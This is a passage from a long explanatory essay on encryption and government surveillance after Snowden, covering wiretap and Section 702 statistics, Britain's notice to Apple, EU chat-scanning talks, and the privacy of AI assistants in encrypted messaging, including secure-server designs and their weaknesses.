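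Defenders of lawful interception can reply that poor security let the hackers in, whatever they found afterward. Even without CALEA, carriers would have kept call records for billing and carried calls without end-to-end encryption. CALEA also allows an interception inside a switch to begin only with a court order or other lawful authority and the involvement of a carrier employee. On this view, enforcing those safeguards and installing security updates would be better than giving up wiretaps that help solve serious crimes.

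As the defenders say, the episode does not show that wiretap systems caused the breach. But those systems gave the hackers more to steal, and the safeguards did not stop them from copying information about court orders. The case against built-in access is stronger for end-to-end encrypted apps than for ordinary telephone calls. A carrier can already hear the calls it handles, so a wiretap system adds to an existing risk. Adding police access to Signal would create a way to read messages that Signal itself cannot read.

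## What the agencies lost and how they adapted

In April 2016 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told reporters that because of Snowden's disclosures "the onset of commercial encryption has accelerated by seven years". He said this had a "profound effect" on intelligence collection, particularly against terrorists. When The Intercept pressed him for the source of the number, he said it came from the NSA. The public evidence suggests that the agencies lost a good deal of readable traffic but kept other ways of getting much of the same information. It is harder to tell how much of the loss was due to the disclosures.

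### Clapper's seven years

Clapper explained that what the NSA "had forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago, was accelerated to now". A forecast made in 2013 for seven years ahead is for 2020, so if encryption reached that level in 2016, it was four years early. A gain of seven years would mean that the NSA had not expected the 2016 level until 2023, ten years after it made the forecast.

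| Reading | Forecast made | Level expected in | Level reached in | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clapper's explanation, taken literally | 2013 | 2020 | 2016 | 4 years |
| Clapper's headline number | 2013 | 2023 | 2016 | 7 years |

Four years follows more directly from his words, but he was answering a question at a breakfast and may have spoken loosely. More importantly, the NSA did not publish the forecast, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of encryption it covered.

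Neither number fits the web well. Firefox loaded 27 percent of pages over HTTPS in 2013 and 39 percent at the start of 2016. A forecast of 39 percent for 2020 would have implied growth of less than two percentage points a year, but HTTPS was already spreading faster than that among the European broadband customers studied before the leaks.

The seven-year figure fits messaging better. FCW's *Clapper* took James Clapper to mean end-to-end encryption, and WhatsApp had finished encrypting its users' messages 20 days before he spoke. A forecaster in 2013 could easily have failed to predict that one company would do this for a billion people. If the NSA meant messaging, the seven years mostly reflect its surprise at WhatsApp's decision, which the disclosures only partly explain.

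The cryptographer Matthew Green told FCW that smartphones and the popularity of messaging had already created the conditions for commercial encryption. He said Snowden, "or rather, the NSA", had "made the case for deploying it". Amie Stepanovich of the digital rights group Access Now told NBC News that she was not sure what metric Clapper was using, and that he was speculating about what would have happened without the leaks. Any estimate of the leaks' effect involves some speculation, but Clapper's is weaker than most because nobody can check the forecast behind it.

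Clapper also said that any encryption could be broken with enough time and the right technology. He was therefore describing collection that had become slower and more expensive, and he did not say how much had stopped.

### Jihadist groups and encryption

In 2014, two private intelligence companies studied whether terrorists, the group Clapper had singled out, changed their behavior after June 2013. The companies reached opposite conclusions.

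Recorded Future, which analyzes public material on the web, compiled a timeline of encryption programs released by jihadist groups. From 2007 al-Qaeda had relied on Mujahideen Secrets, mainly for e-mail. Three organizations released new programs within about six months of the leaks, according to Recorded Future's *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 1*. The Global Islamic Media Front (GIMF), an al-Qaeda media group, released one for mobile phones in September 2013. ISIS released its own in November, and another al-Qaeda group, the Al-Fajr Technical Committee, followed in December. Recorded Future concluded that the pace of innovation had increased.

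For a follow-up, Recorded Future worked with ReversingLabs, a malware analysis firm, to take apart some of the programs. *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 2* (2014) reported further releases and found that the groups were using well-known public ciphers such as Twofish and AES. This is generally safer than inventing a cipher, since outside experts have had years to look for mistakes in the public ones. GIMF's download page also warned users about recent news of "the cooperation of global companies with the international intelligence agencies". Christopher Ahlberg, Recorded Future's chief executive, defended the link to Snowden in GBH's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data* (2014), calling the evidence "as close to proof that you can get".

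The second company, Flashpoint Partners, searched more than 2.5 million posts on 38 jihadist networks for terms such as "encryption" in English and Arabic and found that they became less common after the leaks, Vice reported. The Daily Dot reported 198 mentions of the Arabic word, with 156 between May 2012 and May 2013 and only 42 after the disclosures began. Flashpoint argued that mentions would have increased if the leaks had sped up the adoption of encryption. It also found no significant change in the underlying methods. The main advance had been to extend encryption to instant messaging and mobile phones, according to the findings quoted in Techdirt's *New Study Says There's No Evidence That Terrorists Changed How They Communicate*.

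The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions, because Recorded Future counted programs and Flashpoint counted public discussion. Flashpoint acknowledged that it could not see private messages. People who have just read about mass surveillance may also stop discussing their security on an open forum, so the drop in mentions is weak evidence that they were encrypting less. Mentions were also rare, at about one for every 12,600 posts, so a single popular release could change the trend. One such release, a program for Google and Yahoo chats, came out in February 2013 and would have raised the earlier count.

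Recorded Future's evidence is thin too. There were only three programs, and other causes could explain them. Smartphones were spreading, and ISIS was breaking away from al-Qaeda and may have wanted its own software. The program that GIMF released in September could have been in development before June. GIMF's warning is the most persuasive detail because it refers to news much like the PRISM reports. The leaks probably gave some already cautious groups another reason to improve their tools. But neither company measured how many messages the groups encrypted or what the NSA could no longer read, so we can't tell from their studies whether the effect was profound.

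Recorded Future also found no sign that the groups had abandoned American services. The groups were adding their own encryption on top, perhaps because a user of an obscure foreign service stands out more. The American companies could therefore still see who was contacting whom. Some jihadists later tried to hide this as well. Flashpoint's *Tech For Jihad* (2016) describes their use of virtual private networks and the Tor Browser, which hide users' IP addresses from the sites they visit.

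### People targeted under Section 702

The number of people targeted under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, has risen almost every year, though one might expect it to fall if encryption had made compelled access useless. The total for 2017 comes from HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and the later totals come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

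| Year | Estimated targets |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 129,080 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

The 2025 total is 2.7 times the 2017 total and 20 percent above the 2024 total. The total has fallen only once since ODNI began reporting it, in 2020, and ODNI partly attributes that decrease to the pandemic.

These are estimates of people, made by counting the addresses and phone numbers the government has selected for collection. If ODNI doesn't know that two of them belong to the same person, it counts two targets, so some of the growth could come from people using more accounts. ODNI also lists shifts in priorities, world events and technology among the reasons the total changes. In April 2025, for example, the surveillance court approved a new category of collection on the international drug trade.

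The series is good evidence that the agencies still find the power useful, since analysts must explain in writing why they expect each selector to produce foreign intelligence. It is much weaker evidence of how much they can read. An order for a Gmail account may produce years of readable mail, while one for a WhatsApp account produces mostly metadata, yet each adds one to the total. Encryption could even raise the total if analysts have to follow more accounts to learn what they once learned from a few.

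### Wiretaps that met encryption

American courts provide a more direct measure by reporting each year how many court-ordered police wiretaps encountered encryption and how often investigators failed to get the plaintext. The reports cover only criminal cases, so they don't measure encryption's effect on the NSA.

Encryption was rare in the early wiretap reports. *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times* (Dissent, 2014) quotes Wired's account that state police failed to break a suspect's encryption in nine cases in 2013. By 2025, encryption was common, according to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

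| Year | State wiretaps that met encryption | Not deciphered | Federal wiretaps that met encryption | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 7 | – | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 258 | 220 | 350 | 313 |
| 2025 | 229 | 217 | 296 | 269 |

Investigators encountered encryption in 13 of 4,148 authorized wiretaps (0.3 percent) in 2015 and in 525 of 1,735 (30 percent) in 2025. They failed to decipher 486 of the 525. The true share for 2025 is probably higher, because prosecutors had not yet reported on 329 of that year's wiretaps. Without those, the share is 37 percent.

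The 2015 figures came out two months after Clapper's remarks, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used them to argue that the problem was shrinking. An FBI spokesman replied that agents could now tell when they were likely to encounter encryption and "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors", as The Washington Times (2016) reported. Wiretaps that nobody requests don't appear in the statistics, so the figures understate the problem by an unknown amount.

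Factors other than encryption contributed to the 58 percent drop in wiretaps between 2015 and 2025. Total wiretaps fell 24 percent in 2025 alone. According to the courts' report, much of that decline came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had worked through a backlog the year before. Homeland Security investigators also reported far fewer wiretaps, which they attributed to government shutdowns, staff losses and new priorities.

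A wiretap can still be useful when police can't decrypt everything it intercepts. Suppose they tap Ben's phone for 47 days, the average in 2025. They hear his ordinary calls and read his SMS messages, but can't read his WhatsApp messages. The wiretap counts as undeciphered even if he arranged the crime in an ordinary call. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3 percent in 2025 although there were fewer taps, which suggests that wiretapping still works, though we can't tell from this how many arrests encryption prevented.

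### The "going dark" debate

The FBI calls its loss of access "going dark" and argues that investigators with a valid court order increasingly cannot read what the order entitles them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes two broad kinds of proposal in response. One would extend the wiretapping law CALEA beyond telephone and broadband companies to more kinds of services. The other would give companies new duties, such as keeping the ability to decrypt customers' communications.

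For years the FBI had little data to support its case. In September 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI technology official, admitted that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). A Justice Department lawyer at the same event could not say how often encryption blocked an investigation.

The best-known reply is *Don't Panic* (2016), a report from Harvard's Berkman Center. It was written by a group that included security experts and former intelligence officials. The report predicted that most companies would not adopt end-to-end encryption, because they need readable data for advertising and for features such as account recovery. It also predicted that metadata would stay readable, because networks need it to deliver messages. The group expected internet-connected cameras, televisions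 and cars to give investigators new sources of information.

The report's prediction about companies was wrong for messaging. WhatsApp completed its encryption two months after the report appeared, and Messenger followed in 2023. The prediction has held up much better for e-mail and ordinary cloud storage, and Instagram's withdrawal of encrypted messages in 2026 is close to what the group expected. The report's prediction about metadata was right.

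Both sides were therefore partly right. "Going dark" is a poor description of agencies that can target hundreds of thousands of people through American companies. But the number of undeciphered wiretaps has grown, and the alternatives don't always make up for the loss. A phone's location may place a suspect near a robbery, and a doorbell camera may show who came to the house the night before, but neither records what the visitors planned.

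### Metadata, purchased data and hacked devices

Metadata is the easiest substitute for message content, because most encryption doesn't hide it. If Ana messages the same three people every time she visits a certain town, an agency can learn a good deal about her without reading the messages. The government can demand such records from companies. ODNI counted 268,369 distinct identifiers in the information collected in 2025 under a separate power over business records, up from 63,260 the year before. A few large requests could produce such an increase, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

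Agencies can also buy data. Some phone apps send their users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers resell the data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency buys "netflow" records about Americans' internet traffic. These records show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not its content. A tap on an encrypted line collects much the same information. Buying it requires no tap or court order, and HTTPS does not prevent the sale.

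An agency can get the content itself by breaking into a phone. Ben's phone has to decrypt Ana's message to show it to him, so software hidden on the phone can then copy it. Police who have seized a locked phone first have to get past its passcode. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI went to court to make Apple help it get into the gunman's iPhone. It then found an outside company that could get into the phone without Apple's help.

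Hacking costs far more per person than tapping a cable once did. If an agency pays $1 million for a way to break into phones and uses it on 100 of them before the manufacturer fixes the flaw, each phone costs $10,000. At that rate, a million phones would cost $10 billion, whereas an agency tapping one busy cable could once read a million people's email for little more than the cost of reading one person's. The agency therefore has to decide who is worth hacking, which is roughly what Christopher Soghoian hoped encryption would achieve. The exception is breaking into a company that holds many people's readable data, as Salt Typhoon did at the telephone carriers.

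### Britain's order to Apple

A government can also use the law to stop a company from giving up its access to users' data, as Britain has done with Apple's cloud backups.

Apple can decrypt iCloud backups unless the user turns on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to backups, photos and notes only on the user's devices. Apple keeps the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars either way. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue a "technical capability notice", a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The agencies still need separate authorization to obtain anyone's data.

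Britain issued the first notice in January 2025, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The notice covered the encrypted backups of American and British users. In February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, although the notice is still secret.

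Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The government wanted to keep even the names of the parties secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal named them in a published judgment, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Britain dropped the first notice after months of pressure from the Trump administration, then issued a second that applied only to British customers. The date of the second notice is unclear, since Reuters puts it in July but press reports of a British-only notice go back to October 2025. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the government, announced in August that Apple had filed a new complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, described the narrower demand as Britain's second attempt after losing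 the first fight.

On 19 November 2026 three judges confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The government had argued that even confirming the notice existed would harm national security. The judges were not persuaded, partly because newspapers had already reported the notice, apparently based on official briefings. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

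New users in Britain still can't turn the protection on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Those who already had it will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had set no deadline by late November. The protection remains available in other countries.

The restriction can also affect people outside Britain. Suppose Ana in Leeds and Ben in Lyon talk over iMessage, and Ben has turned on Advanced Data Protection. A tap on the cable between them doesn't reveal what they write. But if Ana's phone backs up the conversation under the standard settings, Apple can open the backup, and British police with the right authorization can read both sides of the conversation.

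Apple took only weeks to withdraw the feature, while end-to-end encryption took years to reach most users of messaging apps. Apple didn't need anyone else's cooperation, and neither did the companies that encrypted their data-center links in 2013. Because the feature was optional, many British users probably noticed no change.

The government argues that a judge can already authorize the search of a home, a parcel or a car, and that the same should apply to online data. Its spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple questions whether the law lets the government regulate the security features it offers customers, and whether the notice interferes with their rights more than necessary.

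The comparison with a house search works for an individual case, but less well for the notice, which affects every British customer in advance, when nearly all of them will never be suspects. A thief or foreign agency that obtained Apple's keys could use the same access. Apple already accepts this risk for everyone who keeps the standard settings, in Britain and elsewhere. If the notice requires only the access Apple has under those settings, it is a smaller step than forcing WhatsApp to make its messages readable, though nobody outside the case can be sure what it requires.

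It is also uncertain how many serious criminals such an order would catch. The security specialist Robert Graham pointed out in 2016 that the building blocks of end-to-end encryption are freely available online, so terrorists can write their own software whatever the law requires. GCHQ officials argued in 2018, as Martin recalls, that criminals would not simply change services once they knew police had access to one. Experience with default settings supports the officials' view in the case of careless criminals, who, like most people, leave those settings unchanged. Graham's argument is stronger for the organized groups that intelligence agencies worry about most, some of which had been releasing encryption programs since 2007.

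### Scanning proposals in the European Union

The European Union has been considering a different kind of access law since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". The original proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude those messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

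Companies may voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. The law allowing this lapsed earlier in 2026, but in July the EU restored it until April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The dispute is now about the permanent rules. The Council, which represents the member governments, wants to let companies scan everyone's messages, while the European Parliament prefers mandatory scanning aimed at suspects. In June, Meister (2026) published internal documents on this split in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Talks at the end of September again failed to settle the dispute, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

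Negotiators also disagreed on whether companies could look for new abuse images and signs of grooming as well as known images, and whether a judge would have to approve the scanning. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the proposal, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter shortly before the ambassadors' meeting urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

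If the exclusion survives, the law will not cover WhatsApp's messages and will apply mainly to services whose operators can read what users send. Instagram joined that group in May, when it dropped end-to-end encryption. Companies would then determine whether the scanning rules covered their users' messages by choosing whether to encrypt them end to end.

### Cables and data that governments tried to move

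Despite these changes, most traffic still passed through the same hubs. Farrell and Newman expected states that felt exposed to isolate themselves from the network or reshape it, and several governments and companies tried to do so after 2013.

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the NSA had monitored, backed a direct cable to Europe that would avoid the United States. The cable, EllaLink, opened between Brazil and Portugal in June 2021, eight years after the first disclosures. Yahoo had encrypted the links between its data centers in five months. As Drezner predicted, people responded faster where they could change software than where they had to build something expensive.

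The new cable also offers only limited protection from American surveillance. A Brazilian who opens Gmail still sends data to Google, which must obey American orders wherever the cable runs. Routing traffic outside the United States doesn't keep it away from the NSA either. The agency tapped Google's and Yahoo's private links in Britain, and it has more legal freedom abroad than at home.

In 2013, Deutsche Telekom proposed keeping traffic between German users inside the country. The plan required rival network operators to cooperate, and it never became the general rule. It would have kept some messages off foreign cables, but Germany's own intelligence service, the BND, taps the large internet exchange in Frankfurt. Users who trust the BND more than the NSA would still have gained something, but encryption protects the content of messages from both agencies.

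Other governments focused on where companies store data. Since September 2015 Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Brazil considered a similar rule but left it out of its 2014 internet law. In mainland China a local company operates Apple's iCloud and stores customers' photos and documents inside the country. Storing data domestically may make it harder for foreign agencies to get, but it also gives local authorities easy access, and for many Russian and Chinese users those authorities are the greater danger.

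After the leaks, Microsoft offered its European business customers local storage, but this does not remove an American company from American jurisdiction. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if they store it abroad. A European customer who wants to escape such orders has to choose a provider outside American jurisdiction or keep sole control of the encryption keys. Few have left the big American companies, and in July 2026 Google and Microsoft still received the mail for 38.6 percent of the popular domains that accept it.

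## AI services that need readable text

A company that only stores files can let its customers keep the encryption keys because it doesn't have to read the files, but an AI service has to read whatever its users ask about. When a user asks a chatbot to check a contract, TLS hides the prompt from anyone tapping the cable, but the company's server decrypts it and passes the text to the model. The company can keep a copy, which a court can order it to hand over.

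A language model can't work from encrypted text because it predicts each word from the text before it, and good encryption removes every pattern it could use. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that a service could feed encrypted text to a model but would get no useful answer.

### Assistants inside encrypted chats

An AI assistant can give its provider access to end-to-end encrypted messages without breaking the encryption, because the messages are readable on users' phones. Suppose Ana finds 200 unread messages in a group chat and asks for a summary. Her phone has already decrypted them and can send the text to a model on the provider's servers. The provider then has text that it couldn't read before, and Ana has made that choice for the other members, who wrote most of the messages.

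Knodel and colleagues compare sharing decrypted messages with an AI service to a friend decoding your letter and showing it to someone else. No code can prevent that, but the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up an app to send copies automatically.

The formal definition of end-to-end encryption lets nobody but the sender and recipients learn anything about a message's content, so even a summary reveals too much. It could tell a company, for example, that a group was planning a strike. Knodel and colleagues also conclude that companies can't train a shared model on encrypted messages without breaking the promise of end-to-end encryption, because models sometimes repeat parts of their training data to other people.

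They recommend running assistants on the user's own device where possible. If text has to leave the device, no third party should be able to see it, and the service should use it only to answer that user's request. They also want assistants in encrypted apps to be off by default. Consent is harder to arrange fairly in a group, where one member's agreement exposes everyone's messages.

Which messages an AI assistant receives depends on the feature. In early 2025, a question typed into WhatsApp's search bar went to Meta's assistant without anyone else's messages. When users called the assistant into a group chat, it received the messages that mentioned it and direct replies to those. Meta could train on such queries, and users could not opt out.

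### Models on the phone

If the model runs on Ana's phone, her messages never leave it, but memory limits the size of the model a phone can run. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can cut that to about 4 gigabytes by storing the parameters less precisely, but the leading models are far larger. Apple and Samsung therefore run some AI features on the phone and send harder requests to servers.

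A local model also doesn't guarantee privacy if the assistant keeps a readable record of what it processes. A thief or investigator who gets into the phone could then find text that Ana deleted from the chat.

### Secure servers and what the phone checks

Apple and Meta have built servers that are supposed to process readable text without letting even their own staff see it. Meta announced its system, Private Processing, in April 2025 for WhatsApp features such as summaries and writing suggestions. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that these features would be optional and that people could keep their most sensitive chats out of them.

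Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes what happens when someone like Ana asks for a summary. The system relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the machine's operating system and administrators should not be able to read.

1. Her phone obtains a credential proving that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp, without revealing whose. It contacts Meta through another company's relay, which hides her numerical address.
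2. Meta's equipment picks a server without knowing who is asking. The server's AMD processor has already calculated a digital fingerprint of the software that started on it.
3. The processor signs a report containing that fingerprint, a random number from Ana's phone and a digest of the server's new public key. It signs with a key specific to that chip.
4. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It checks that the random number is its own, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare and that Meta has not revoked it.
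5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages so that only that server can open them.

This check is called attestation. A website's certificate identifies the domain the phone has reached, and attestation also identifies the software running there.

The server has no lasting storage for requests. When the session ends, it discards Ana's messages and the temporary calculations that many AI services save to speed up the next answer. If she asks a follow-up question, her phone sends the earlier conversation again. Someone who breaks into the server tomorrow should therefore find nothing from today, much as forward secrecy prevents a stolen key from decrypting previously recorded traffic.

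Eligible researchers can inspect the programs that Meta runs, but not the models or the standing instructions Meta gives them. The Cloudflare log makes it hard for Meta to run an unlisted program secretly, but someone still has to check whether the listed programs are harmless. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the design and the code, and the firm reported its findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Users can also export a record of what their phones sent.

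Web searches are an exception, because when a prompt requires current information, the model sends a search query in plaintext to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows five per prompt. Up to 500 characters about Ana's illness or legal trouble could still leave the protected server with each prompt. She can see the queries afterward or turn searching off.

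Apple introduced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design exceptional but noted that Apple needed access to unencrypted data because methods of computing on encrypted data couldn't handle large models. In a June post, the developer Simon Willison described the goal as preventing leaks even to Apple engineers who had logged in to a server to fix an outage (Willison 2024).

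The system originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only software it has approved. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers.

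| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone checks | That Apple has approved the server's software | That the processor is genuine and the software is in Cloudflare's log |
| What the server keeps | Nothing after the request | Nothing after the session |
| What outsiders can inspect | All published programs, plus test servers for researchers | Programs, for eligible researchers, but not models or standing instructions |

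Meta says it wants to preserve "the same level of privacy" as end-to-end encryption, though it acknowledges that the system depends on different technology and different guarantees. Knodel and colleagues consider secure hardware a substantial improvement over an ordinary server but object to treating it as equivalent to end-to-end encryption. They are right, because Ana relies on the mathematics, the app and their phones when she messages Ben, but she also relies on AMD, NVIDIA and the people guarding Meta's buildings when she asks Private Processing for a summary.

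The design weakens compelled access. A court order for Ana's past requests should produce nothing, because the company hasn't kept them. A government could instead order the company to install software that copies future requests. The logs and published programs would make that software difficult to hide, but they couldn't stop a company from openly withdrawing the protection, as Apple did with encrypted backups in Britain.

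### Attacks on secure hardware

In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a computer's memory and the slot it plugs into. The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, and TEE.fail exploits this repetition for clues about the data.

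Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail works on its replacement, DDR5, and so against the newest protections from Intel and AMD, SecurityWeek reported. The attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the attacker also has to control the core of the machine's operating system.

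The most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with a stolen key could run an unprotected machine and still produce a report that passed the check. The researchers showed that this also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which run many AI models.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither planned to issue a fix, SC Media reported. Both companies consider attacks that need physical access to be outside the scope of these features. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but much less reassuring when the purpose is to keep data from the servers' owner, who has physical access to them.

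Meta accepts that physical attacks might defeat the hardware's guarantees and notes that researchers have sometimes bypassed them just by controlling the host machine. The memory on its NVIDIA chips and the connections between those chips are unencrypted, though Meta argues that their speed and construction make them hard to tap. Its defenses include guarding the data centers and publishing a list of authorized processors. Apple keeps a similar permanent record of the Google machines it uses. If phones accept only listed machines, a key stolen from a chip bought elsewhere should be useless, and an attacker would have to tamper with a machine in the company's fleet.

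Hiding who sent each request limits what an attacker can gain by tampering with servers. Suppose the attacker controls 10 of 10,000 servers and requests are spread evenly among them. The attacker can read 0.1 percent of requests but can't choose whose. If Ana makes 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one reaches a compromised server is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Over time the attacker will read requests from many people, but this is a poor way to follow Ana. A dishonest operator could read more requests by sending more traffic to the compromised servers, but still couldn't single out Ana's unless the messages themselves identified her.

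### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware with readable text. The server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt.

The earlier RSA example, with 55 and 27 as the public key and 3 as the private key, shows a simple version. Ana encrypts 2 as 18 and 3 as 42. The server multiplies 18 by 42, divides by 55 and sends back the remainder, 41. Ana raises 41 to the 3rd power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 6. The server has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number.

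RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted numbers, while a language model also needs addition and more complicated functions. Newer schemes can both add and multiply, and researchers approximate the other functions with long combinations of the two. But each multiplication reduces the encrypted number's capacity for further computation, so the server has to restore it repeatedly through a slow step called bootstrapping.

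*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) on their open-source system Themis, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) report current processing times for Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The times are per token, which is a word or part of a word that a model processes. An H100 is a graphics chip widely used for AI.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
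|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, February | Write one token | GPU | Under 100 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues, September | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

Without encryption, processing such a prompt takes a small fraction of a second. At 100 seconds a token, a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours. Speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips, because they spend time exchanging data. Eight H100s were 3.7 times as fast as one, so the same prompt used more than twice as much total chip time.

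The methods are improving quickly, however. An older method took Fan and colleagues 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, more than four times as long as their own. Knodel and colleagues had cited a company's estimate of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized model. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, 100 seconds of computing costs about 8 cents. The estimates may not cover models of the same size, but the gap is large enough to suggest progress. A patient user might soon pay for a short answer about a medical record, but a chatbot that replies immediately is still far off, particularly with a larger model.

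### Recall and assistants that read the screen

Microsoft's Recall is a clear test of how quickly companies respond to fears that an AI product will read private data. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a Windows feature that would take screenshots every few seconds and make them searchable. A screenshot of an open chat contains readable text, even if the app encrypted the messages in transit. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, called Recall a "plaintext honeypot" in 404 Media's interview *Signal’s President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*.

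Security experts and the public immediately objected to Recall. Microsoft postponed the planned June launch, made the feature opt-in, and required users to sign in with Windows Hello, its identity-verification system, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*. The release slipped by almost a year. ITdaily's *Signal Closes Windows Recall’s Eyes* reported that users could filter out sensitive content such as passwords, but that Microsoft didn't treat messaging apps as sensitive unless the user added them.

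Signal then acted on its own by blocking screenshots by default in its Windows 11 app, a change the developer jlund (2025) announced on 21 May 2025 in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. Microsoft had announced Recall a year and a day earlier, but it had only just begun reaching users, as Thurrott's *Signal Windows App Now Protects Conversations From Screenshots by Default* noted.

| Date | Change |
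|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Microsoft announces Recall |
| June 2024 | Microsoft postpones the launch and makes Recall optional |
| Spring 2025 | Microsoft begins releasing it |
| 21 May 2025 | Signal blocks it by default on Windows 11 |
| September 2026 | Apple announces that Siri can read the screen |
| 20 November 2026 | Signal restricts screen-reading assistants on iPhones and Android phones |

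Microsoft could change course within weeks because it controlled the product and had not yet released it. Users mostly complained, since few had a setting to change. The case is also easier than a secret program would be, because Microsoft had publicly described the feature and wanted people to buy computers that included it.

Signal moved to block AI assistants from reading messages on phones less than three months after Apple announced Siri's Onscreen Awareness. The block was aimed at that feature and Google's Gemini Intelligence, according to Cluley (2026) in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*. Both can read what is on the screen to answer a question or carry out a task, such as adding a dinner to the calendar. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for EFF, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the restriction as a useful new barrier and noted that it is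 on by default.

On Android, Signal's protection against AI assistants works only where the app can detect an assistant trying to read the screen. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) adds that Signal lacks robust tools against such assistants, particularly on Macs. Users can also turn the protection off, and a user who does so may let an assistant read messages that other people sent. An app can hide its window only by methods the operating system allows, so Signal still depends on Apple, Google and Microsoft.

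Whittaker argues that this dependence threatens Signal's existence. In November 2025 she said that giving an agent access to Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being" (Fortune, *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, 2025). In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026), she compared the operating systems to the oceans in which apps have to swim. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, her view is that an agent able to read decrypted messages makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy.

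Encryption still protects Signal messages from a cable tap and from Signal's own servers, even when an AI assistant reads the screen. The maker of an operating system could always have read the screen too, but assistants make this routine. A system that reads screens for millions of people creates readable copies that didn't exist before, and some of them may go to a server.

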